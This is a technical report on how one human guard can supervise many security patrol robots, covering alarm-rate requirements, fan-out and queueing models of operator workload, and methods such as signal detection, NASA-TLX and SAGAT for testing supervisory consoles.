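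The last addition lets the patrol team's commander take control of the robot on arrival, using a laptop or a handheld controller. During trials, a military policeman compared the robot to a police dog, which can guard a door or go ahead into an unexplored area. Carroll and colleagues compare the handover to one air traffic controller passing an aircraft to another. Both people continue to monitor the robot, and both are responsible for avoiding conflicts. That gives some protection if one of them misses something, but each could also assume that the other is steering.

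### The numbers in the requirements

For the outdoor robot, Cory and colleagues list a nuisance alarm rate and a false alarm rate "not to exceed one" per robot per shift. The wording could mean one alarm of each type or one in total. They also require the robot to detect at least 95% of intruders at sites in the two highest security levels and 90% at the two lower ones.

A limit of one alarm per shift could still allow thousands of harmless alarms for each real one. At a site with eight robots, three shifts a day and one real intruder a year, even the stricter reading of the requirement permits 8 × 3 × 365 = 8,760 harmless alarms a year. Guards who see that many might reasonably stop taking alarms seriously.

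The detection requirement also covers only a moving person between 2 and 100 metres away. It applies only while the robot is standing still, because the robot searches only when it stops. If its searches cover a stretch of fence for a tenth of the time, and an intruder crosses that stretch in a moment, the chance of detecting the crossing is about 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. A site would need more robots, longer stops or fixed sensors to raise that chance.

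Cory and colleagues report that combining a thermal camera with radar gives over 99% detection and a false alarm rate below 1%, and that early tests produced almost no nuisance alarms. These results, from tests by the developers and the Army, are encouraging, but a percentage is hard to compare with a limit on false alarms per shift. If the rate meant 1% of searches, a robot that searched 300 times in a shift could raise three false alarms and exceed the limit.

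The limit for the indoor robot was one navigation failure per robot per shift. Laird and colleagues add that production models would have to meet a stricter limit of no more than one "platform-lost" incident a month. Under the first limit, eight robots working three shifts a day could get lost 24 times, so the guard might have to rescue one every hour, which is too often to call the system autonomous.

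In 1994 the developers gave the maximum number of robots as 32, and by 2003 they had raised it to 255. This is a limit of the software, not a finding about how many robots a guard can supervise. Carroll and colleagues call the number "theoretical" and say that computing power and radio bandwidth restrict it in practice. The "resources" it counts include fixed sensors and guard trucks as well as robots. Since 255 is the largest number that fits in one byte, it may reflect how the software numbers its devices. The tests in 1994 used two real robots and four simulated ones.

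The alarm limits can be used to estimate a guard's workload. If all 255 resources were outdoor robots and each raised one harmless alarm in an eight-hour shift, an alarm would sound every 113 seconds on average. If each robot raised one nuisance alarm and one false alarm, the average interval would be 56 seconds. The guard would then spend about four-fifths of the shift assessing harmless alarms, assuming 45 seconds per assessment, as Bandlow and colleagues did in their queueing model. The console could show live video from only four robots at a time.

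Companies still advertise the ratio of machines to people. Just Security quotes Anduril's description of its drones as teams "under the command of a single human operator". A buyer would also need to know how often the drones call that operator and how many calls the operator can answer in time.

### Stating an aim and letting the robots divide the work

MDARS allocates the guard's attention by choosing which robot the guard should deal with next. In a system Sandia National Laboratories built later, the operator states an aim and the software chooses the robot. *The Sandia Architecture for Heterogeneous Unmanned System Control (SAHUC)*, by Love, Amai and colleagues, describes a three-dimensional map on which the operator can ask for a point to be watched, a border patrolled, an area searched or a person followed. This approach is related to play-calling, in which an operator calls up a ready-made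 team action by name.

Each vehicle first checks whether it could carry out each objective. It then estimates how long the job would take, how far it would have to travel and how much energy it would use. The software combines these estimates, M, into a cost for vehicle *i* doing objective *j*:

C(i, j) = β₁M₁(i, j) + β₂M₂(i, j) + … + βₙMₙ(i, j)

The operator sets priorities through the weights, β. Raising the weight on time makes the team faster, and raising the weight on energy saves its batteries. The software then looks for the set of assignments with the lowest total cost. In the basic version, each vehicle is assigned to at most one objective, and vice versa.

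For example, suppose the robots are assigned to minimize their total arrival time. Robot A is 20 seconds from a walking person and 30 seconds from a gate. Robot B is 50 seconds from the person and 40 from the gate. Sending A to the person and B to the gate gives a total of 20 + 40 = 60 seconds, while the opposite gives 30 + 50 = 80, so A follows the person. The person then turns back and is 60 seconds from A and 25 from B. Keeping the assignments would give a total of 60 + 40 = 100 seconds, while swapping them would give 30 + 25 = 55.

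The software adds a penalty for switching, because robots that kept changing jobs for small gains would get little done. In this example, the robots swap only if the penalty is below 45. The estimates are deliberately rough because Love and colleagues preferred a good answer within seconds to the best answer minutes later, which is a reasonable choice during an intrusion.

*Enhanced Physical Security through a Command-Intent Driven Multi-Agent Sensor Network* (Love, Amai and colleagues, 2015) tested this in two small experiments, each repeated ten times. In one, three ground robots shared three objectives, and the software recalculated the assignments about every tenth of a second and chose the obviously correct ones. In the other, a person being followed moved suddenly, and two robots swapped jobs within a few seconds. The experiments show that the allocation works in simple cases, but they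 did not measure the operator's understanding or workload.

Sandia also staged an intrusion at its robot test range, with one operator in a control room, three ground robots and a drone. The operator knew that an open gate was a weak point and set a robot to patrol it. An actor slipped through behind the robot, which detected him after it turned round. (The SAHUC paper instead reports that the camera detected him as he tried to cross.) The operator asked for the intruder to be tracked, and the software sent the drone because it was fastest. When the intruder hid under a tarpaulin, the operator asked for a view of that spot, and a ground robot went to look underneath. The operator then used the robot's loudspeaker to tell him to surrender.

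Love and colleagues point out that the operator managed all this while explaining the system to visitors and answering questions, which suggests that the workload was low. However, the operator presumably knew that an intruder was coming, and the system detected the intruder through a satellite-positioning backpack instead of image recognition. The operator therefore had no long wait and no false alarms from animals such as foxes to dismiss. The drone also had a safety pilot and a second pilot watching the sky, so the ratio of people to vehicles was higher than one to four.

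An operator who only states aims has less to do, but may find it harder to see why a robot has driven away. If there are more objectives than vehicles, some objectives get no vehicle, and an operator who has asked for a gate to be watched might wrongly assume that a robot is watching it. The console should therefore show unassigned objectives at least as clearly as assigned ones. Operators can overrule the software at every level, by forcing an assignment, choosing a route or driving a vehicle themselves, but only if they notice that they need to.

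SAHUC also depends heavily on radio links. Love and colleagues planned to test it with deliberately poor communications, which would test supervision better than another demonstration with good ones.

### What the Pentagon requires of an interface

Although the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, its interface requirements are a useful summary of what any supervisor's console should do. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

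These rules apply even to the base-defence weapons that are exempt from senior review. For weapons that need the review, senior reviewers must verify that the interface meets the rules before the weapon is fielded. For exempt weapons, the military service or agency developing the system must do this. The directive also lists "faulty human-machine interaction" as a possible cause of weapon failure, so designers cannot blame only the operator for mistakes caused by a confusing screen.

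The demands are sensible but loose. A light that shows whether a robot is switched on counts as feedback, but it would not help a guard who needs to know which part of the fence is uncovered. Similarly, a procedure for switching something off can be clear but slow.

MDARS's certainty percentage shows how hard it can be to make an alarm understandable. The percentage measures how well the sensor readings match a person, and a person in the yard is usually an employee. A guard who hears "80% certain" may think that intruders cause four out of five such alarms. At the site with one intruder and up to 8,760 harmless alarms a year, nearly all the alarms could be harmless whatever percentage the robot announced. A designer could test whether guards understand this by asking how many of the next hundred "80%" alarms they expect intruders to cause.

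### Turning the goals into tests

Most of these goals, as the designers stated them, are too vague to test. The table suggests a test for each. Only the numerical limits come from MDARS.

| Design goal | Where it comes from | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Call the guard only when a person is needed | Carroll and colleagues | Over 30 ordinary shifts, count the calls and the share in which the guard did something the software could not |
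| Raise few harmless alarms | Cory and colleagues | Count nuisance and false alarms separately, in all weathers; the limit is one per robot per shift |
| Miss few intruders | Cory and colleagues | Send actors across the boundary at random times and count how many the guard correctly identifies |
| Keep the robots from getting lost | Laird and colleagues | Count the failures and the minutes the guard spends on each; the limit is one failure per robot per shift |
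| Deal with the most urgent event first | Everett and colleagues | Trigger three events together and record the order in which the guard handles them and the longest wait |
| Show the whole site on one map | Carroll and colleagues | Cover the screen without warning and ask which parts of the site no robot or sensor is watching |
| Hand control to the team on the scene | Carroll and colleagues | Ask the dispatcher and the team separately who is steering the robot |
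| Carry out the operator's intent | Love and colleagues | Set more objectives than there are vehicles and see whether the operator notices which one is unassigned |
| Make clear who does what | Department of Defense | Pause the system and ask the operator what it will do next if nobody touches the controls |
| Provide a clear way to switch functions off | Department of Defense | With several alarms active, measure the time from the operator's decision until the robot stops |

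The test for missed intruders is stricter than the original requirement because it includes times when the robot is moving or elsewhere, and it counts an intruder as detected only if the guard recognises them as an intruder. A system could meet Cory and colleagues' 95% requirement and still do badly on this test.

A console can also meet the limit on nuisance alarms but miss too many intruders. On the outdoor robot, the radar has to confirm what the thermal camera detects, which removes many harmless alarms. If the camera picks up 20 harmless movements in a shift and the radar wrongly confirms 5% of them, the guard gets one nuisance alarm, which is just within the limit. But if each sensor recognises 97% of real intruders and their misses are independent, the pair confirms only 0.97 × 0.97, or 94%, which is below the required 95%. Each sensor would have to recognise about 97.5% for the pair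 to pass.

A designer who cannot improve the sensors has to choose which requirement to relax. The choice should depend on how much harm a missed intruder would do and how many alarms the guards can properly assess. An ammunition store might accept ten alarms a night caused by foxes if it hires enough guards to assess them.

Low workload conflicts with awareness in a similar way. At the site with eight robots, a system that just met the stricter reading of the alarm limit would call the guard about once an hour, which risks the out-of-the-loop problem. Checking each robot's camera once an hour, at 30 seconds a robot, would take the guard only four minutes. But the designers wanted the guard to do nothing until called, and a guard who finds the checks pointless may click through them.

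An evaluator should therefore measure workload and awareness in the same session. Having an actor cross the fence in the fifth hour of an uneventful shift would be a harder and more realistic test than having one arrive ten minutes into a demonstration.

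## How many robots one person can supervise: the models

The MDARS limit of 255 robots and other devices came from its software. The human limit is called the fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working effectively. Researchers have tried to calculate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

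### From two times to a number of robots

Suppose a robot patrols for 9 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 1 minute. While it patrols, the supervisor has time to help nine other robots. Counting the first robot makes ten. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the general formula in this way:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

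In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive the same formula from the share of the supervisor's time that one robot takes up. Each cycle lasts NT + IT, and the robot needs the supervisor for IT, so its share is IT / (NT + IT). In the example, the share is a tenth, so ten robots take up all of the supervisor's time.

Fan-out depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A manager who tolerates slow, hesitant patrols gets a longer neglect time, and so a higher fan-out, from the same robots. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. On a perimeter, this would raise fan-out but make the guarding worse, because the robot would pass each stretch of fence less often.

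Interaction time has four parts: choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the command. A better joystick shortens only the time spent giving the command. Olsen and Goodrich think that understanding the robot's situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are.

The formula assumes identical robots doing independent jobs. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to help the rest of the team. Suppose two ground robots each need 2 minutes of help after 20 minutes of patrol, and a drone needs 1 minute after every 3. Together, the three robots take up only 43% of the supervisor's time. But helping both ground robots in a row takes 4 minutes, which is longer than the drone's 3-minute neglect time, so the supervisor has to return to the drone in between.

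### Adding the time robots spend waiting

A real supervisor doesn't reach every robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add a waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 2 minutes for its 1 minute of help, the fan-out falls from 10 to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

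Robots wait mainly because the supervisor is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed a problem. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of wait with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated aircraft on bombing missions. The mean wait was 35 seconds when the supervisor was busy and 264 seconds when the supervisor hadn't noticed the problem. Including these waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped.

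In one version of the console, the operator was on the loop, meaning the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% because operators failed to notice other problems, such as an aircraft flying into a danger area. Another version recommended schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the experiment is weak evidence about which console is best. The finding that unnoticed problems cause more waiting than queues do is firmer because it held in both the easy and the hard missions.

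The formula counts time spent waiting in a queue as if it used up the supervisor's time, which is a weakness. With four robots in the example, each cycle lasts 12 minutes and the supervisor works for only 4 of them. Counting the wait makes more sense when a problem goes unnoticed, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded such waits only when the operator was doing nothing else. The wait also depends on the size of the team, so a wait measured with ten robots would be too long for four. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

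### The guard as a queue

Queueing theory can calculate how the wait grows with the team. The figures here are assumptions, loosely inspired by the MDARS limits on nuisance alarms and navigation failures. Each robot causes two events per eight-hour shift, one of each kind, and each event takes the guard 5 minutes on average. If *S* is the mean handling time and *ρ* is the fraction of the shift for which the guard is busy, then

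mean wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

| Robots | Events per shift | Guard's time occupied | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 17% | 1 min |
| 16 | 32 | 33% | 2.5 min |
| 32 | 64 | 67% | 10 min |
| 40 | 80 | 83% | 25 min |
| 48 | 96 | 100% | grows without limit |
| 255 | 510 | 531% | more than five guards needed |

The formula assumes that events arrive at random and independently, that one guard handles them one at a time, and that handling times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones. If every event took exactly 5 minutes to handle, the waits would be half as long.

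These robots have a fan-out of 48, because each needs 5 minutes of help after 235 minutes alone. The queue stops clearing at that team size, so the team must be well below 48 robots for alarms to be answered. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit here means supervising at most 33 robots.

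The mean wait also obscures how uneven the waits are. With eight robots, the guard is free when five events in six occur, but the rest wait 6 minutes on average. In the earlier example of the cleaner, the veto came too late if the guard was busy for 9 seconds or more. Here, about one veto in six would be too late, even though the guard is idle for 83% of the shift.

At the site with 32 robots, a second guard sharing the queue would cut the mean wait from 10 minutes to less than 40 seconds, because both guards would rarely be busy at once. With 255 robots, six guards could just keep up, but it would take eight to keep each one busy less than 70% of the time.

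### What ranking the alarms changes

MDARS put the most urgent event first. Suppose intruder alarms always rank above lost robots at the site with 32 robots. The mean wait for an intruder alarm falls from 10 minutes to 5, and the wait for a lost robot rises to 15. The average over all events is still 10 minutes, because ranking doesn't reduce the guard's work.

An intruder alarm still has to wait while the guard finishes the current job. If the guard stops helping a lost robot whenever an alarm comes in, the alarm's mean wait falls to 2.5 minutes, all of it spent waiting while the guard handles other intruder alarms. The calculation leaves out the time the guard needs to resume the interrupted job.

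Ranking also does not separate thieves from foxes, since both trigger intruder alarms. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a system that shows a guard the camera images with the most movement, which in a windstorm would be images of waving trees.

People may also work less well when software chooses their next job. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had 30 people search for disaster victims with eight simulated robots that kept breaking down. People who saw a list of all the failures and chose for themselves fixed 17.8 per session, compared with 17.0 when the console showed only the quickest repair and 15.7 when it showed only the oldest failure. In theory, showing only the quickest repair should have led to the most repairs, because always doing the shortest job first completes the most jobs.

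The first two figures differ little, and the people with the full list missed more victims (15, against 13 and 11). Still, the shortest-first rule did not produce the advantage that the theory predicts. In an earlier experiment with six robots, every repair was equally hard, so the order should not have mattered, but people given one alarm at a time took longer to respond to victims than those with the full list. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people lose awareness when they have to switch to a robot they didn't choose. A guard's console could avoid some of this loss by showing the ranked list and letting the guard choose.

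### How few alarms are real

Suppose there is one real intrusion per 100 robot-shifts, where a robot-shift is one robot working one shift. The robots detect 95% of intruders and each raises one nuisance alarm per shift. In 100 robot-shifts, the guard then gets 0.95 real alarms and 100 harmless ones on average:

share of alarms that are real = 0.95 / (0.95 + 100) = 0.94%

About one alarm in 106 would then be a real intrusion. Perfect detection would raise that only to one in 101, while cutting nuisance alarms by 90% would raise it to about one in 12. The assumed rate of one intrusion per 100 robot-shifts is also very high for most sites, since eight robots working three shifts a day would encounter an intrusion every four days or so.

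A good guard improves these odds greatly. One who dismisses 99% of the nuisance alarms and recognises 90% of the real intruders would send patrols to 1 harmless event and 0.86 real ones in 100 robot-shifts, so almost half the patrols would find an intruder. A guard who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time but catch no intruders. A site should therefore measure how often its guards recognise real intruders separately from how often they dismiss harmless alarms.

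### Predicted and observed teams

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood gave people 18 simulated robots to search a maze, far more than they could use, and measured fan-out as the average number of robots one person kept active. The console and the kind of task stayed the same throughout. When obstacles filled 35% of the maze, fan-out was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 for robots that could plan a way around. With 22% obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots reached 9.1.

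Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much too long to predict what people did. Users redirected the robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it short trips because they didn't trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which ends when the robot stops making progress or gets a new command.

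A stricter test is to use measurements of one team to predict another team's performance. Crandall and colleagues measured 13 people steering robots and used the results to predict how quickly 24 others would finish a search with three robots each. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complicated mazes with the less capable robots, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had parked their robots in different areas and waited for targets to appear nearby. The model couldn't account for this strategy because it treats the robots' jobs as independent. Guards might do the same by posting robots along a fence.

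*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared four prediction methods. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to carry objects out of a maze in eight minutes, and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. Teams of six and eight robots collected about three more objects than teams of two, but also left more robots inside. The best team size was between four and six robots.

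None of the methods predicted this consistently. The estimate from NT / IT + 1 rose with the size of the team in which the times were measured, and was right only for times measured with six or eight robots. People with few robots had time to give them unneeded attention, which shortened neglect time. A site that measures neglect time in a trial with two robots could therefore underestimate how many its guards can handle. The formula with waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. A third method, which also used the robots' performance, predicted a best team size of three from most teams' data and five from the six-robot team's. The fourth counted active robots, so its estimate couldn't exceed the size of the team it was measured on.

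Crandall and Cummings then simulated the whole team, including how people chose which robot to help and how long that took. Averages over 10,000 simulated runs matched the observed results fairly well, though they slightly underestimated performance and were less accurate for team sizes far from the measured one. This approach needs more data than a formula does, but a site could use it to estimate the number of missed alarms, which matters more than the number of busy robots.

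One person can supervise more machines when they need little steering. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could redirect up to 16 missiles before their performance fell, and cite air traffic control studies with a limit of 17 aircraft. Neither figure transfers directly to security robots, which may need a guard to free them from mud or judge a stranger's intentions.

### Where the assumptions fail

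The result of the queueing example depends heavily on the handling time. If every event took 45 seconds (as in the model by Bandlow and colleagues) instead of 5 minutes, 32 robots would occupy the guard for only 10% of the shift, and the fan-out would rise from 48 to 320. A site therefore needs to measure how long its guards take to handle the events that occur there before it chooses a number of robots.

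Events also cluster. If a gust of wind triggers alarms on all eight robots at the small site, the last alarm waits 35 minutes, even though the mean wait over a normal shift is one minute. Intruders choose when to come, so a designer cannot assume they will arrive at an average moment. The wait during the busiest quarter of an hour is a safer basis for staffing than the mean wait.

The formulas treat interaction time as fixed, but Crandall and colleagues describe a switching period in which the person works out what has happened while the robot's performance may still be falling. Recovery time depends partly on how long the robot was alone. Suppose long waits raise the handling time at the site with 32 robots from 5 minutes to 6. The guard is then busy for 80% of the shift, and the mean wait rises from 10 minutes to 24. At 7 minutes, the guard is busy for 93% of the shift and the mean wait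 is 98 minutes. Small delays can therefore make a manageable queue unmanageable, because longer waits increase handling time, which lengthens the waits further.

Too little work can lead to the out-of-the-loop problem, which the queueing formula does not account for. The guard with eight robots gets an event every half hour on average, and the formula assumes that this guard responds as promptly as a busy one. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes simulations in which the operator's speed changes with workload. The fan-out experiments offer little data on operators with little to do. Sessions lasted 8 minutes for Crandall and Cummings, 15 for Lewis and colleagues and 30 for Cummings and Mitchell, who also ran their missions several times faster than real time.

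Researchers disagree on whether fan-out is an upper limit on team size. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* uses mathematics and simulations to show that the largest manageable team depends on how much the two times vary and on the order in which the person helps the robots. In that analysis, the maximum always equals or exceeds the fan-out. These limits may be higher than the observed ones because a simulated operator doesn't lose track of a robot unless programmed to.

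### Separating the robot from the person's estimate of it

The most recent models address the problem Olsen and Wood ran into, which is that neglect time mixes what the robot can do with what the person believes it can do. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into the time a robot can work by itself and the time a person estimates it can. The first sets an upper limit on fan-out. The further the person's estimate is from the truth, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit.

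In the example with ten robots, each can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. A supervisor who distrusts the robots and returns to each after 4 minutes has time for only five. A supervisor who overtrusts them and returns after 19 minutes leaves each robot idle for 10 minutes in every 20-minute cycle, so on average only five of the ten are working. An evaluator could check for either error by asking supervisors how long each robot will work alone and then timing it.

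*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a similar simulation built for this research. Players direct robots that carry keys to locks. Each time players visit a robot, they estimate how long it will work on its own. The software records how many robots are active each second, which gives the observed fan-out.

*Fan-Out Revisited* found that the two most common older models overestimated fan-out and that the new model was more accurate. A second study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), found the same advantage in a new task with less predictable conditions. Whether the older models overestimate or underestimate fan-out seems to depend on the task, since Crandall and Cummings had found that the formula with waiting time underestimated it. Nobody has yet shown that the new model can predict how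 many patrol robots a guard can supervise through a night.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends the model to people who command robots in groups instead of one at a time. Group commands make much larger teams possible, including those in field exercises where one person supervised 100 or more vehicles. But Perkins found that as the team grows, the operator becomes less able to observe and direct individual robots.

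## How a supervisory interface is tested

The fan-out models estimate how many robots a guard could handle, but only a test with people can show whether guards using a particular console notice a stuck robot or stop a mistaken confrontation. According to *Human Factors in Security* (2018), a paper from Sandia, evaluations of security systems often leave out the person reading the console, even though good methods exist for testing that person.

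In a typical test, a participant supervises simulated robots while the experimenter plants events whose true cause is known. Software logs how the participant responds to each one. The instruments below add different kinds of data to that log.

### Intruders found and alarms missed

The most direct measures are of task performance, such as the share of intruders found, the time from an alert to the right action, and the number of events nobody handled. One of these can improve while another gets worse. Coovert, Prewett and colleagues (2010), in *Development of Principles for Multimodal Displays in Army Human-Robot Operations*, reviewed 18 studies of people controlling several robots. With more robots, people often completed more actions in total but made more errors and tended to react more slowly.

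Evaluators who measure response times need a rule for alarms that nobody answered. Suppose users of one console answer all ten alarms in 30 seconds each, while users of another answer six in 15 seconds each and never notice the other four. The second console has the shorter mean response time because the mean leaves out the missed alarms. If the evaluator instead counts alarms answered within 40 seconds, the first console scores ten and the second six.

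A guard with poor awareness can also get good results, for example by sending the patrol to the right gate out of habit. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) warn against inferring awareness from performance in their guide for US military testers, *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, because knowing the situation only makes a good decision more likely. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate link between awareness and performance.

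### Skill and readiness to call an intruder

A guard who calls every alarm an intruder finds all the intruders. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the skill of telling intruders from harmless events. It uses the hit rate *H*, which is the share of real intruders that the guard calls intruders, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of harmless events that the guard calls intruders. (Here "false alarm" means the guard's mistake, not a faulty sensor's.) The measure of skill is

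d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For a 90% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, d′ = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. Guessing gives zero. The measure of readiness is c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2, which is negative for people who call "intruder" easily and positive for people who hold back.

| Console | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
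| A | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| B | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | +0.18 |
| C | 75% | 7.4% | 2.12 | +0.39 |

Consoles A and B have the same hit rate, but on a night with 100 harmless alarms, A's users would send out 20 unnecessary patrols and B's only 5. Console C has a lower hit rate than A, but only because its users are more reluctant to report an intruder. They are just as good as A's users at telling intruders from harmless alarms, and the site could make them less reluctant with new instructions instead of a new screen.

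The calculation assumes that the evidence for intruders and the evidence for harmless events follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real alarms. It also fails when a participant finds every intruder, because *z* of 100% is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this problem by adding half an event to each count.

In *Method for Determining the Sensitivity of a Physical Security System*, Speed, Gauthier and colleagues propose measuring d′ for the whole system, including the sensors, rather than for the guard alone. This would suit patrol robots, because intruders the software filters out would also count as misses.

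### Workload

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, the participant rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. In the full procedure, which NASA set out in its manual, the participant also sees each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the participant picks it, so the weights add up to 15:

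workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) / 15

Here are invented answers from a supervisor who has just dealt with three alarms at once.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

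The weighted score is 1,000 / 15 = 67. The plain average of the six ratings, known as the raw TLX, is 52. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, found nearly the same gap in an online study of only seven people, whose ratings gave 65 with weights and 52 without. They want researchers to keep the weights and show all 15 pairs on one page to save time. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, call the weighting obsolete and describe the raw version as recommended. Either version can work for comparing two consoles, but comparing a weighted score from one study with a raw score from another reveals little.

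Babaei and colleagues have more basic doubts and recommend caution. A score of 80 doesn't mean a third more workload than 60, because ratings don't rise in a straight line with workload. Poor performance can also cause high ratings rather than result from high workload, since people who have just failed at a task may rate it as harder. In their own experiment, NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire showed little sign of measuring the same thing or of detecting the differences that interface designers care about. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether combining the six ratings into one number is valid at all.

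For guards, the worst problem is probably that the rating averages workload over time. If workload is 10 for 470 minutes of a shift and 95 for the other 10, the average is 12. People score about the same for doing nothing. Babaei and colleagues cite two groups who averaged 12 and 15 when they only had to wait. An evaluator can ask for a rating every few minutes, but this interrupts the boredom. A better option is to replay the busy ten minutes afterwards and ask the guard to rate them. NASA reports that in a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation, ratings given during a replay agreed closely with ratings given at the time.

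A secondary task measures participants' spare mental capacity without asking them to rate it. While supervising the robots, a participant might have to press a key whenever a tone sounds, or answer radio checks. Slower or missed responses suggest that supervising left little spare capacity. The choice of task matters because people can often listen and watch at once more easily than they can watch two things. A supervisor overloaded with video might still respond to every tone, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the workload was low. A secondary task also adds work, so radio checks that guards already do are better than an artificial task.

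### Questions on a frozen screen

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, the experimenter stops the simulation at an unexpected moment and blanks the displays. The participant answers questions on the three levels of awareness (perception, comprehension and projection), and the experimenter checks the answers against the simulation's log. Mica Endsley, who defined those levels, developed the technique in the 1980s.

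*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, recommends SAGAT as the current best practice. It advises holding the first freeze no earlier than three minutes into a trial and later ones at random, three to six minutes apart. Each freeze should last at most two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Participants need three to five practice trials beforehand, and researchers should not add up scores across the three levels of awareness.

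Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected 85.5% of the differences that researchers expected to find, and in the 64 studies that used it as intended, it detected 94%. An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), asks questions one at a time while the task continues and the displays stay visible, and scores how quickly people answer correctly. SPAM detected 64% of the expected differences.

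The evidence for SAGAT's validity is good but not independent, because it comes from Endsley's own reviews, though these cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Failing to detect an expected difference doesn't always mean the method is flawed, since the difference may not exist. Researchers also disagree about how well the two methods predict performance. Moens and colleagues rate SAGAT higher, while Green and colleagues consider them similar.

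SAGAT cannot show whether a guard would have looked up a forgotten fact in time, because the screen is blank during the questions. Evaluators cannot pause a real intrusion, so the technique is suited to simulators and staged exercises.

### The NIST method for robot supervisors

SAGAT's questions must fit the operator's task, and questions written for pilots don't work for someone watching robots. Scholtz, Antonishek and Young of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore outlined a method for evaluating supervisory interfaces for robotic vehicles by how much awareness they give the user, in *Evaluation of a Human-Robot Interface* (2004). They carried it out in *Implementation of a situation awareness assessment tool for evaluation of human-robot interfaces* (2005).

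In one study, researchers wrote scenarios and SAGAT questions for a person supervising a self-driving road vehicle. They used two experiments to refine the questions and procedure, then applied the refined method to their own graphical interface in a third to find out how sensitive the method was. Refining the test first is the most useful part of the method, because a low score on an untried test could mean a bad display or a bad question, and an evaluator who starts by comparing two products cannot tell which.

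The same steps would work for a perimeter. The evaluator first has to find out what a supervisor needs to know. Sandia National Laboratories' *Intrusion Detection System Alarm Station Operator Interface Improvements* describes doing this for alarm stations with a goal-directed task analysis, which uses interviews to identify the operator's goals and then the information each decision requires. For the depot with two robots and a drone, the questions might be these.

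| Level of awareness | Question during the freeze | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which robot has stopped moving? | The one that the log shows as stationary |
| Comprehension | Which stretch of fence can no robot see? | The gap in the logged camera coverage |
| Comprehension | Which open alarm most needs a person? | The one that experienced guards chose beforehand |
| Projection | Which robot will need help next? | The one that does, when the simulation runs on |

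Researchers use a pilot experiment to remove questions that everyone gets right or that people can answer by guessing. If one of four stretches of fence is uncovered, a random guess about which one is right a quarter of the time.

The evaluator then checks sensitivity by degrading the display, for example by hiding the shading that marks uncovered fence. Suppose 80% of participants answer the coverage question correctly with the shading and 45% without it, while their answers about stopped robots stay the same. The coverage question is then sensitive to the change. If the coverage scores also stayed the same, either the question is poor or the shading never helped. A comparison with a rival console is worth doing only after this check.

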